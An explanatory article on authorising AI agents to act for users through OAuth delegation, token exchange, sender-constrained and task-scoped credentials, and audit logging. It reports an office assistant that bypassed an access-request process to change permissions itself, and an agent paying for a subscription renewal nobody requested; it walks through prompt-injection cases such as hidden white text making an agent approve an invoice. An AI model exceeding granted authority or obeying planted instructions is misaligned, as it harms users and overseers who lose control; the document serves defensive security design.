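# Binding an AI agent to the user who started it: task-scoped credentials, permission limits and audit

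## How software is given permission to act for a person

An AI agent is software in which a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text, chooses and carries out actions over several steps. It acts through tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, query a database, edit a file or make a payment. Companies now connect agents to the systems their employees use, so that an employee can hand over a task in a sentence. Those systems already have rules about who may read or change what. The people who wrote them mostly had in mind either a person at a keyboard or a program that does one predictable thing, and an agent fits neither description well.

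OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, uses invoice processing to compare an employee, conventional software and an agent. In its example, a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee processing invoices recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and asks someone. Conventional payment software stops because the renewal matches none of its rules. An agent may infer that invoice processing depends on the subscription and try to pay. The payment system may well accept the vendor and the amount, although nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract.

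Suppose Priya, a finance analyst, asks an agent to reconcile the March supplier ledger and email a summary to her team. Reconciling means comparing the company's record of what it owes and has paid with the suppliers' statements, and explaining the differences. Priya has permission to read and write the ledger, approve payments and send mail. The agent needs to read the ledger and send mail for this task, but not to approve payments. It may also need to write to the ledger, but Priya didn't say whether it should correct the errors it finds or only report them.

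### How a tool call reaches a company system

The model in Priya's agent produces only text, so it cannot open the ledger itself. The program around it, called the harness, gives the model text, passes its tool calls to other systems and can refuse those calls. At the start of a task, the harness assembles a prompt. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) lists what a prompt contains: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and material from the agent's memory or outside sources. The harness also describes the available tools and their arguments. The model replies with a short structured message, which does nothing in any company system until the harness passes it on. The message names a tool for reading the ledger and gives "suppliers" and "March" as its arguments.

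The harness then checks the message. Díaz and colleagues describe a policy engine, a set of fixed rules that runs outside the model and intercepts each call, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. One of their sample rules blocks any purchase above $500 and requires confirmation for purchases between $100 and $500. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock that the network company Cloudflare published in August 2026, sets a stricter default. The harness refuses every call that the task's policy does not list.

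If the call passes, the harness attaches a credential and sends a network request to the ledger system, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The ledger system checks the credential and returns either the March entries or an error. The harness adds the reply to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this loop until the task ends.

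The credential should stay in the harness throughout, because anything in the text that the model reads can turn up in its output. OpenAI advises companies to keep credentials out of that text. But the harness governs only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent can also run commands that open their own network connections, checking its tool calls achieves little, so Silverlock puts separate controls on the network.

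### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

When a request arrives, the ledger system has to establish who is calling, which is authentication, and determine what that caller may do, which is authorization. A password, a fingerprint or a cryptographic key can serve as proof of identity. Access-control systems grant permissions to principals, which can be people, organisations or programs.

Successful authentication can hide an authorization failure. In *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* (Biometric Update, November 2026), product developer Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an office assistant that was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and, within seconds, tried to change the permissions directly. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do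 this. Even a flawless sign-in would have established only who was asking, not whether the assistant could grant access on that person's behalf.

### An ordinary OAuth grant

Before there was a standard way to lend access, a person who wanted one program to fetch data from another often gave the first program their password for the second. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password, usually in readable form, and can access everything the password protects for as long as the password works. The owner cannot cut off one program without changing the password, which cuts off all of them. A break-in at any one program exposes everything the password protects.

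OAuth replaces the shared password with an access token, a digital credential that a program presents to a service to show what it may do there. The 2012 document is the basic standard. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft revision dated October 2026, would replace it and drop features that proved insecure. Both versions define four roles. In Priya's case, the harness is the client, the program that requests access. The ledger system is the resource server, which holds the data. The company's sign-in service is the authorization server, which issues tokens. Priya is the resource owner, although the term fits her poorly because she can use the ledger but the company owns it.

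A grant under the draft runs as follows.

1. The harness sends Priya's browser to the authorization server. The web address carries the harness's registered identifier, the permissions it wants, the address to which her browser should return, and a scrambled version (a hash) of a random secret that the harness has just generated.
2. Priya signs in at the authorization server, which asks whether she approves the request. The harness takes no part in the sign-in and never handles her password. The draft also lets the server establish approval by other means, so a company could settle some approvals in advance.
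3. If the answer is yes, the server sends her browser back to the harness with an authorization code, a temporary string that should expire within ten minutes.
4. The harness sends the code straight to the authorization server, together with the original secret and proof of its own identity. The server hashes the secret and compares the result with what it received in step 1. A thief who copied the code out of the browser would lack the secret and get nothing.
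5. The server returns an access token and, optionally, a refresh token.

From then on, the harness attaches the access token to each request it makes to the ledger. The token is short-lived and lasts an hour in the draft's sample response. When it expires, the harness can send the refresh token to the authorization server and receive a new access token without asking Priya again. The new token's permissions can be narrower than the original grant but never broader. The refresh token never goes to the ledger system. It usually lasts much longer than the access token, so a program that holds one can keep working long after the person has closed the browser.

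Each permission is expressed as a scope, a label that names a kind of permitted action. OAuth doesn't prescribe a list of scopes, so each authorization server defines its own. Priya's company might have "ledger.read", "ledger.write", "payments.approve" and "mail.send". The harness should request only the scopes it needs, and the server can grant fewer than it requested. These scopes are coarse, so a token with "ledger.read" covers every month in the ledger because the label doesn't limit access to March.

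A token can also carry an audience, the service or services the authorization server issued it for. If the harness sends the ledger a token meant for the mail system, the ledger must reject it. Without that check, anyone who ran or broke into one service could collect the tokens sent to it and replay them at another.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Hardt and colleagues recommend more secure sender-constrained tokens, which work only with a secret key held by the token's rightful holder.

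The draft allows the resource server, here the ledger system, to check the user's own permissions as well as the token, and to refuse a request even when the token is valid and has the right scope. If Priya moved to another department at noon, a ledger that made this check could refuse her agent's requests at 12:01, while one that relied on the token alone would keep answering them until the token expired.

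### Service accounts and audit logs

Much software doesn't act for any particular person. A payroll run or a nightly backup has to work whether or not any given employee is signed in, so administrators give the program a service account, which belongs to the software and has its own permissions. OAuth supports this with the client credentials grant, in which the program proves its own identity and receives a token without any user taking part. Service accounts suit software that does the same job every night for years. But as Silverlock points out, they often come with long-lived keys and broad permissions that administrators rarely renew, and if an agent needs access for only a few minutes, such a key still works long after the agent has finished.

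Many organisations nonetheless run agents on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for programs. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations do this, while only 21.9% treat agents as principals in their own right. When several agents share one key, the receiving system cannot use it to tell them apart or to identify which employee started each one.

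An audit log records who did what to which data, and when. Investigators use it after something has gone wrong, and auditors use it to check that the rules hold in ordinary times. A useful log of agent activity distinguishes reading from changing data since, in Silverlock's example, an agent that read ten thousand records poses a very different risk from one that modified ten thousand. It should also let an investigator look up what a given agent did, and what any person or software did on a given person's behalf. However, a system can log only the identities that reach it. When an assistant borrows an administrator's account, Vuppala writes, the change usually looks legitimate because an administrator's account made it, and the log doesn't show which employee asked for it.

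### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its privileges for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a system directory and therefore had permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there. The code had not malfunctioned, but the compiler held "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. Hardy's remedy was to make the user supply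 the permission to write along with the file name, so that the compiler would never use its own privileges for a user's request. An agent that runs on a powerful service account and takes requests from every employee is in much the same position as that compiler.

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent will read, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it for interview. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately. They can't enforce that separation in a language model, which receives instructions and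 data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so the post concludes that there may never be a complete fix. By July 2026 that was the prevailing view among security researchers, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google's scans of public web pages found 32% more malicious cases of prompt injection in February 2026 than in November 2025, though neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

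### What Priya's request leaves to settle

Suppose one supplier's March statement contains a line in white type instructing any AI system to approve an outstanding invoice. The agent has to read the statement to reconcile the ledger. If the model follows the instruction, the harness receives a call to approve a payment. If the harness has no rule against such calls and its credential carries all of Priya's permissions, the payment system will accept the call, because the token is valid, has the right scope and belongs to a user who approves payments.

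Whether this can happen, and what anyone could find out afterwards, depends on choices that Priya's company makes before she types her request. These choices determine whose authority the agent uses. It can use Priya's, with the agent either hidden behind her name (impersonation) or identified alongside her (delegation), or it can use the authority of its own account. The choices also determine who can limit that authority, whether the limit can apply to a single task, as with the task tokens that OpenAI describes, and whose name an auditor sees in the payment log in June.

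## Impersonation, delegation and the agent's own account

The ledger system has access to the identities in the credential sent with each request, but not to the conversation in which Priya asked for a reconciliation. An agent can appear to the system in three ways.

Under impersonation, the agent uses Priya's token, or a copy with fewer permissions, and the token identifies only her. The ledger applies her permissions and logs the reads under her name, as if she had opened the March entries herself.

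Under delegation, the token names both Priya and the agent. The ledger still relies on Priya's permissions, but it can also apply a rule to the agent, such as refusing all writes from agents. Its log can show that the agent read the entries on her behalf.

The agent can also sign in with its own account, a kind of service account. The ledger then checks that account's permissions and logs the agent's name, no matter who asked. Priya's name is logged only if the harness records it. As with Hardy's compiler, a colleague with no access to the ledger could get the same summary through the agent, unless the harness checks who is asking. The account also lacks some of Priya's access. For example, it can send mail from its own address, but it can't search her mailbox unless someone shares it.

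Suppose the agent follows the instruction in white type in the supplier's statement, and the harness allows the resulting call. If the agent holds Priya's full token, the payment system approves the invoice and records Priya as the approver. If it holds a delegated token with the same scopes, the payment system still approves the invoice, unless it has a rule against approvals by agents, but the record can name the agent as well as Priya. If the agent uses its own account, approval depends on whether an administrator gave that account the power to approve payments. Naming the agent doesn't block the approval by itself, but it lets the payment system refuse approvals by agents and helps an investigator trace what happened.

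### Token exchange, claim by claim

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines both impersonation and delegation. A program that impersonates Priya has all her rights within a defined setting, and services in that setting cannot distinguish it from her. A program with delegated authority keeps its own identity, and services recognize it as her representative.

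In token exchange, the harness sends a single request to the authorization server. The request includes a subject token, which identifies the person on whose behalf the harness requests access, and can name the service and scopes needed. It may also include an actor token, which identifies the agent. The server checks each token, applies its own policy and returns a new token. If the harness sends only the subject token, delegation is impossible because the server has no second identity to record. Even if the harness sends both, the server can omit the agent from the new token.

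A request can list several services, but it then covers every listed scope at every listed service. A harness that needs to read the ledger and send mail does better with a separate exchange for each. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if someone revokes the old token, the new one may keep working unless the company's own system passes the revocation along.

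The new token is often a JSON Web Token, a signed set of labelled statements called claims. For Priya's task, it might decode to this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-sign-in",
  "aud": "supplier-ledger",
  "exp": 1775034900,
  "scope": "ledger.read",
  "sub": "priya",
  "act": {
    "sub": "reconciliation-agent-4821"
  }
}
```

The "iss" claim names the server that issued the token, and "aud" gives the audience. The "exp" claim gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 09:15 UTC on 1 April 2026. The "scope" claim allows the holder to read the ledger and nothing else. The "sub" claim, short for subject, names Priya, whose authority the token carries. The "act" claim, short for actor, names the agent using that authority, and without it this would be an impersonation token.

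The "act" claim holds only an identity. Jones and colleagues exclude fields such as an expiry time or an audience from it. The token has a single list of scopes, so it can't specify one set of permissions for Priya and a smaller set for the agent. The authorization server has to work out the right list before it issues the token.

Actor claims can also nest. Suppose the agent hands its figures to a reporting service. The service needs to read the ledger again, so it exchanges the token it received for one of its own. In the new token, "sub" is still Priya and "act" names the reporting service. That "act" claim contains another, which names the reconciliation agent. The nesting runs from the current actor on the outside to the earliest on the inside.

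A service that receives such a token must base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor, because earlier actors are "informational only" under the standard. If Priya's company forbids agents to write to the ledger, the ledger therefore can't apply that rule when a reporting service passes on an agent's request. The authorization server would have to apply it when the reporting service asks for its token.

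The subject token can carry a "may_act" claim before the exchange, which names a party that may act for the subject. If Priya's token names the reconciliation agent in this claim, the authorization server can compare the claim with the actor token and reject any other program. Both the claim and the check are optional.

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes an attack that became public on the OAuth group's mailing list in February 2026. An attacker who controls a program in the middle of a delegation chain sends the server a subject token from one delegation and an actor token from another. Both tokens are genuine, so a server that checks them separately will sign a token for a delegation that never happened. Requiring a matching "may_act" claim would presumably catch some of these mismatches. Sweeney proposes instead that the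 server sign a receipt at every step, so that anyone could trace the chain back to the user's original consent.

### The same two claims the other way round

WorkOS, which sells sign-in and access-control software to developers, uses "sub" and "act" in its agent tokens but swaps their contents. According to its *Your AI agent shouldn't inherit your admin's permissions* (2026), "sub" identifies the running agent and "act.sub" identifies the user who delegated to it. For Priya's task, the agent would be the subject and Priya would be inside the actor claim. But WorkOS describes the roles as the standard does, calling the agent the actor and the person the source of the authority.

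A log tool written for RFC 8693 would read this token as showing that Priya acted for the agent. Suppose the hidden instruction succeeded, and in June an auditor searches for payments that agents approved. The tool finds Priya in the actor field and attributes the approval to a person, so the search misses the payment. A search for every action taken on Priya's authority misses it too, because the tool looks for her in "sub". A tool written for WorkOS's order would also reverse the roles when reading standard tokens, listing Priya as the one who acted and the agent as the one who authorized it.

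WorkOS's order has an advantage when a log keeps only "sub", because the log will still show that an agent was involved. With the standard order, the same log would record Priya and omit the agent. The disadvantage is that an older ledger that looks up permissions by "sub" will have an entry for Priya but may have none for the agent.

| How the agent appears | "sub" | "act" | What a log that keeps only "sub" shows |
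|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Priya | absent | Priya |
| Delegation, RFC 8693 order | Priya | the agent | Priya |
| Delegation, WorkOS order | the agent | Priya | the agent |
| Agent's own account | the agent | absent | the agent |

WorkOS also puts a "sub_profile" claim in every agent token, always set to "ai_agent", and a tool that checks it can avoid the mistake. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an April proposal to the IETF, would use the same claim to classify the parties. It would also standardize the order, putting the principal who authorizes in "sub" and the one who acts in "act.sub".

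### A delegation that the user signs

In a token exchange, the authorization server vouches for the delegation and Priya signs nothing. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., January 2025) proposes that the user should sign, so that any service, including one outside the user's company, can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the permissions it is using.

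Their design builds on OpenID Connect, the sign-in layer that sits on top of OAuth. Priya signs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there, a step that the agent's vendor could carry out in the background. The service then relies on three tokens:

- A user ID token describes Priya. It is the token that the provider already issues at an everyday sign-in.
- An agent ID token describes the agent. It can contain a bare identifier, or extend to documentation of what the agent can and cannot do.
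- A delegation token authorizes the agent to act for Priya, and she signs it. It contains a reference to each of the other tokens, such as a hash, and can state the goal and limits of the task. It should also have an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether Priya has withdrawn it.

A service confirms that the delegation token refers to a valid user and a valid agent before it grants access. If someone attached Priya's delegation to a different agent, the references wouldn't match.

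South and colleagues also want the signature to ensure that the user knowingly granted the listed privileges, which seems optimistic. If software on Priya's laptop signs whatever the harness sends it, the signature proves only that the software had her key. Unlike ordinary OAuth, the design also requires employees to have signing keys. Even so, large companies have taken up the idea. WorkOS reports that in October 2026 AWS and the security company Keyfactor published an architecture in which the user signs a delegation, and the tool server checks that the user, delegation and agent match before it runs anything.

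### The case for plain impersonation

Impersonation has a great practical advantage: existing services need no changes. Priya's ledger already accepts her tokens and applies her permissions, so nobody has to create an account or modify the ledger to handle a new claim. Microsoft's *Augmenting Delegated Tokens for AI Agent Identity in Teams* (2026), a proposal from its identity engineers, concedes that nothing limits the speed or scale of this approach. The agent also gets exactly the access it needs to read an employee's calendar, mail and documents. Impersonation doesn't have to give the agent all of the user's access, since Jones and colleagues allow it to be limited in scope or time, or even to a single use.

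The engineers object that nobody can govern agents they can't see, and the logs show only the employee. If her agents make her account behave strangely, an administrator can restrict only the employee, which makes her own work harder. Microsoft teams that shipped agents this way resorted to starting each chat message with a tag containing the agent's name, but anyone could type the same tag, and no system used it to enforce anything.

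South and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the problem is that a service lacks information about an agent's abilities. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials, and the portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a physician can. The portal gives it all the patient's records, including a specialist's video assessment, but this agent can process only text. It produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have requested that a human review the video. Narrower permissions would not have helped, because the agent didn't use anything it shouldn't have.

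Delegation in the standard's order also usually works with existing services, because a service that doesn't recognise the "act" claim can ignore it and read Priya's name in "sub" as before. Her company could therefore issue tokens that name the agent long before the ledger can use that information. The ledger's log wouldn't name the agent until its developers made it read the claim, but the authorization server could already record which agent asked for which token. For a company that runs its own authorization server, plain impersonation looks only slightly easier than delegation.

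### Microsoft's two tracks

Microsoft's *Dual-Track Agent Identity* (2026), a design draft that came out of a group chat in April, aims to keep the speed of impersonation for short tasks while giving long-running agents their own accounts. Its test case is an employee with an urgent, one-off job. Ideally, she thinks only about the task and doesn't wait for any set-up, and her administrator acts only if a warning signal appears.

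For such jobs the agent uses the employee's own token with extra claims added. In the sample token in Microsoft's companion proposal, "sub" still identifies the employee. The extra claims mark the session as an agent's, give it a unique identifier, name the software that runs the agent and list limits such as read-only access. Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, adds the claims and signs the token, so the agent's software can't remove them. The services treat the token as an ordinary employee token, while a gateway in front of them reads the extra claims and blocks whatever they forbid. The company can end the agent's session without signing the employee out.

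This falls between impersonation and delegation. The gateway can distinguish the agent from the employee, and so can anyone reading a log that keeps the session identifier, but a service that reads only the usual claims treats the request as the employee's.

The light token also has drawbacks. Microsoft's engineers expected the gateway to be hard to build, and it can check only traffic that passes through the company's network. An agent that runs on Amazon's cloud and calls Salesforce would bypass it. The engineers also agreed that an agent on this track should communicate only with its owner, and that one that talks to others needs a full account. The employee declares her restrictions at the start, and the agent's software translates them into claims. Entra's signature protects those claims from later changes, but it can't show that the translation was right.

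A full account gives the agent its own entry in the company directory, its own audit trail and permissions that people grant explicitly. Setting up its mailbox and chat takes 10 to 15 minutes, which is acceptable for an agent that will run for weeks but too long for a five-minute task. The directory also holds only 300,000 objects by default, and going beyond a million requires coordination with other services. One product manager had eight agent sessions open at once. If every employee at a company of 300,000 ran seven or eight sessions, each with its own account, the company would need more than two million accounts.

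Deleting accounts as soon as a task ends doesn't solve this, because a deleted account counts fully against the quota for 30 days and partly for another 30. The engineers also rejected a pool of reusable accounts, because permissions and audit records from one session would carry over to the next. They thought they could cut set-up to under a minute, but that wouldn't reduce the number of accounts. According to Microsoft's proposal, an agent with a separate account in a separate directory also can't use the employee's calendar or mailbox, however quickly the account is set up.

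Under the draft, every agent would therefore start on the light track, and the employee could promote it when the work becomes long-running. Priya's one-off reconciliation would use her token with the extra claims. If she wanted an agent to work on supplier disputes for months, giving it its own account would start to make sense.

One internal agent, CoClaw, created documents and checked chat messages under its own account, but used a product manager's token to reach her personal files and mail. When it used her token, an administrator couldn't tell its actions from hers. Microsoft has since marked the draft as historical and incorporated it into a shipped implementation, which has separate modes for an agent's own account, a delegated token and a bot.

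### Where the standards stand in late 2026

A proposal to the IETF begins as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit and which expires after six months unless renewed. A working group may then adopt it, and the IETF reviews it further before it can become a standard. Most proposals about agents are still individual drafts, which no working group has adopted.

In an ordinary grant, Priya approves the harness, and the grant has no separate field for the agent that will do the work. The draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) added a "requested_actor" parameter to the request that opens the sign-in page, so that she could approve a specific agent. It also added "actor_token" to the later request that trades the authorization code for an access token, so that the agent had to authenticate itself at that point. The resulting token recorded the chain from the user, through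 the client application, to the agent. The draft went through three versions between May and August 2025 and expired on 26 February 2026. Sweeney credits it with tying the agent to the delegation, but only for the first step of a chain and only at the authorization server.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, has got further. The draft describes how to combine OAuth with existing standards for identifying running programs, and defines no new protocol. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which works on identity for such programs, adopted it, and by 9 September 2026 the draft's IETF page listed a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, as its replacement. Adoption commits the group to working on the text but doesn't make it a standard.

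IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an essay on how that draft came about, argues that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. Otsuka and colleagues are less satisfied with the existing standards, judging that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no adequate way to follow authority through several agents. The two views are compatible for a task like Priya's, in which one person delegates to one agent and the existing claims are enough, but they conflict once her agent hands work to other agents.

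*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) departs further from OAuth. Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, points out that a program registered with one OAuth provider has no identity that another provider would recognise. Under AAuth, every agent has an identifier tied to a signing key, and any service can verify an agent's requests without registering the agent first. A service can admit an agent on that identity alone or also require authorization from a server that represents the person. The first version appeared in April 2026, and no working group had adopted the draft as of its eleventh revision, dated 25 September.

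On 4 June 2026, the IETF approved a new charter for the OAuth working group, replacing one from January 2016. The new charter, *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), adds a work item on "complex delegation", which covers automated agents that work for users, including agents that act across several organisations. Three days before the approval, at a meeting on agents and OAuth, George Fletcher asked how the group should choose among the drafts, since there was too much for one person to read, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). The milestones listed for May 2026 in the IETF's charter history set dates for OAuth 2.1 and two other documents, but none for agent delegation.

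## Tying a task to one user with a short-lived credential

Companies can limit how long an agent's authority lasts without waiting for the IETF. OAuth already has token exchange, and an extension ties a token to a secret key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. OpenAI's guide and Silverlock's design both build on these features. Both have the company issue a credential for a single task when it starts, and the credential stops working when the task ends or soon afterwards.

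In OpenAI's account, an employee's request creates a task, often represented by a task token. The token is tied to the user who made the request and to one agent runtime, the running copy of the agent's software on a particular machine. It can also state the purpose and scope of the work. The harness exchanges the token for narrower credentials, each for a specific service and action. Silverlock uses an identity broker, a service that checks who is asking and creates credentials on demand. Silverlock accepts any protocol, provided the credential is short-lived, limited to the task, usable only by its rightful holder and traceable to both the agent and the person.

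### From sign-in to the first call

Suppose Priya signs in through her company's single sign-on service at 08:50, before she starts any task involving the supplier ledger. This starts her own session, which doesn't involve the agent. The agent's runtime has to prove its identity separately. OpenAI recommends workload identity federation, in which the platform running a program issues a signed statement of the program's identity, so nobody has to store a password for it. Proving its identity doesn't give the runtime the right to open the ledger for Priya or anyone else.

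At 09:10 a user types her request. The harness sends the broker evidence of her session and of its own identity, along with a description of the task. The broker checks that she is allowed to start this agent and issues a task token that lasts, say, ten minutes. Silverlock uses the same limit for a nightly ledger reconciliation in a worked example.

The harness exchanges the task token for a ledger token that names Priya and the agent, carries only "ledger.read" and expires at 09:15. It sends the ledger only this new token, never the task token. It makes a second exchange, for a mail token, only when the summary is ready, so no mail token ever exists if the agent doesn't get as far as the email. At each exchange, the company can also refuse before a request reaches any data.

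This makes the task token the most valuable one to steal. Jones and colleagues warn that if an authorization server lets a program exchange tokens without authenticating itself, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. The broker should accept Priya's task token only from the runtime it was made for.

WorkOS sells a simpler version. According to its technical documentation, *Agent Auth*, the customer's server presents Priya's access token and receives an access token and a refresh token for the agent. A session record at WorkOS replaces the separate task token, and no token can outlast its session. Each token's audience is always the customer's application, so WorkOS doesn't issue a different token for each service. This suits its market of companies that build agents into their own software, but Priya's agent has to reach both a ledger and a mail system.

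### What the harness signs

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, IETF RFC 9449, September 2023) defines one way to make a sender-constrained token. The harness generates a private key, which can create signatures, and a matching public key, which can only check them. It keeps the private key to itself. When it requests the ledger token, it sends the public key and a short statement signed with the private key. The authorization server verifies the signature and ties the new token to the public key, usually by putting a hash of that key in the token.

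From then on, the harness has to sign a fresh statement, or proof, for every request. For Priya's first call to the ledger, the content of the proof might be:

```
{
  "jti": "b7e1-40c2-9d55",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://ledger.example.com/entries",
  "iat": 1775034612,
  "ath": "(hash of the ledger token)"
}
```

"jti" is a unique identifier for this proof. "htm" and "htu" give the request's method and web address, and GET is the usual method for reading. "iat" is the time of signing, 12 seconds after 09:10. The proof's header contains the public key, which the ledger uses to check the signature. The ledger then checks that the key matches the one in the token, that the hash matches the token, that the method and address match the request, and that the proof is recent. A thief who finds the token in a log file at 09:11 can't produce a valid proof without the private key.

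A thief who also copies a proof can replay it, but only with the same token, method and address. Fett and colleagues say servers should accept each proof only briefly, preferably for seconds or minutes. The ledger can also store the identifiers of proofs it has received and refuse repeats. This is harder for a large service, where several machines may answer at one address without sharing a record of those identifiers.

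The signature doesn't cover the request's body, its other headers or the query, which is the part of a web address after the question mark. If the harness asks for "/entries?month=2026-03", the proof covers "/entries" but not the month. When it sends the email, the proof covers the act of posting a message, but not the recipients or the text. Fett and colleagues chose this to keep DPoP simple, and they rely on TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, to protect the rest in transit. But TLS protects a connection only between its two ends, and many companies route traffic through a gateway that decrypts it for inspection. Someone who controlled that gateway could change March to the whole year, or add a recipient, and the proof would still pass.

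The gap is wider for tool calls. A server that uses the Model Context Protocol commonly receives every call as a POST to one address, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. On such a server, a DPoP proof for reading an invoice would differ from one for approving it only in the identifier and the time. The proof establishes that the holder of the key sent a request to that server, but other checks are needed to determine whether the request was acceptable.

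Silverlock puts one of those checks in the harness. The harness builds the complete request, including the arguments and recipients, and freezes it so that a fault or an attack can't change it between the check and the sending. It then compares the frozen request with the task's limits and sends exactly that version. Freezing doesn't protect the request after it leaves the harness. Fett and colleagues let developers add more signed information to a proof, but the ledger's developers would have to write the code to check it.

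The timestamp has a weakness too, because the program that signs the proof also chooses the time. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who signs proofs with future dates on a bank computer, then copies them to another machine and uses them later, out of reach of the bank's audit controls. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value from the server. Even without that value, the token's hash limits the attack, because nobody can sign a proof for a token that doesn't exist yet. Proofs signed in advance for Priya's ledger token become useless at 09:15.

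### Keeping the credential out of the prompt

The model needs neither the token nor the proof, and a token in the prompt could leak in several ways. An attacker might hide text in a supplier's statement to make the model put the token in a web address, so that the attacker's site receives the token when the harness fetches the page. Prompts also end up in debugging logs and in the memory that an agent carries into later tasks. They often leave the company too. OpenAI notes that even a harness on the company's own machines may send prompts and tool results to an outside model provider.

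If a token were tied to a key, anyone who obtained the token through these leaks would also need the key to use it. In Silverlock's design, the harness holds the key and the model never receives it. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, an article by Artis (2026) for the Cloud Security Alliance, instead describes a private key that the agent holds. That is safe only if developers take "agent" to mean the whole program, not the model.

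Agents that run commands need more care. If the harness keeps its token in an environment variable, a named value that programs on the same machine can often read, a single command can print it along with all the other variables. The harness adds the output of every command to the prompt, so the model receives the credential even though nobody intended it to. Running a broker on another machine, or at least in a process that the agent's commands can't inspect, keeps the credential out of reach.

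Even if the agent's commands can't read the private key, commands that run inside the harness may be able to request signatures. Fett and colleagues point out that special hardware can prevent an intruder from copying a private key, but not from using it while the program is online. The intruder can have the program sign proofs, then send requests with them from any machine. The agent's commands must therefore have no access to the signing function or the key.

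### Renewal from Priya's current permissions

The March ledger is messy, and the agent is still working at 09:14. The harness needs another ledger token before the first expires. WorkOS has three settings for this. Its documentation and its article on inherited permissions give the maximum values and a sample configuration.

| Setting | What it limits | Sample value | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| access_token_ttl_seconds | One access token | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
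| refresh_token_ttl_seconds | One refresh token, and so the time between renewals | 1 hour | 60 days |
| max_age_seconds | The whole series of renewals | 1 day | 365 days |

With the sample values, an agent that worked without a break would use at least 288 access tokens in a day and then have to start again with a new request. If a company chose the maximum values, an agent could renew its access for a year, although each token would expire sooner. WorkOS advises setting the overall limit to the realistic length of the task.

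Each refresh token works once. When the harness uses one, WorkOS returns a new access token and a new refresh token. If a thief uses a stolen refresh token first, the harness's attempt should fail, which at least gives the company a warning.

WorkOS also recalculates the agent's permissions at each renewal, from Priya's current permissions and the limits on the agent. If she moves to procurement at 09:12 and loses access to the ledger, the agent's existing token still carries "ledger.read" and works until 09:15, unless the ledger checks her permissions itself. The next token won't include that scope. The delay is at most the life of one access token, which is five minutes with the sample values and never more than an hour. The same limit applies if an administrator removes her from the organisation because she has left the company.

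When Priya logs out, her session ends and WorkOS refuses further renewals, so the agent stops within one token lifetime even though her permissions haven't changed. This gives her a simple way to withdraw her authority, but many users wouldn't expect it. If she starts a three-hour job at 16:30 and signs out at 17:30, the job will stop about a third of the way through. If she only closes her laptop, the session may not end, and the job could still finish.

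In the exchange standard, Jones and colleagues expect that exchanging one temporary credential for another will usually produce no refresh token. They allow one when a program needs access after the original credential has stopped working, for example because the user has gone offline. A company that wants agents to work overnight can use this option, but Priya signing out will then no longer stop them, so someone has to set another limit.

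The designs also differ in what happens if Priya gains permissions during the task. Suppose her manager gives her "ledger.write" at 09:12, and the agent's definition allows that scope. WorkOS calculates the agent's permissions from her current ones, so its next token could include write access that it lacked when she typed her request. In Silverlock's design, the broker checks each renewal against the limits fixed at the start, and can't add to them or extend the task's maximum life. Artis also restricts a renewed token to the same scope or a narrower one, and caps the number of renewals. The stricter rule seems better for a task like Priya's. She asked for a reconciliation when she couldn't change the ledger herself, so she can hardly have meant the agent to change it.

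None of these renewal checks tests whether the agent is doing the work properly, so an agent that has strayed from its task can still renew its access as long as Priya is signed in and still has her job.

### What a leftover token allows

Suppose the reconciliation takes two minutes and the company issues 15-minute tokens. The token still works for 13 minutes after the agent has finished, though it no longer has a legitimate use. At ten calls a second, a thief could make 7,800 calls in that time, while the agent could have made at most 1,200 during the task.

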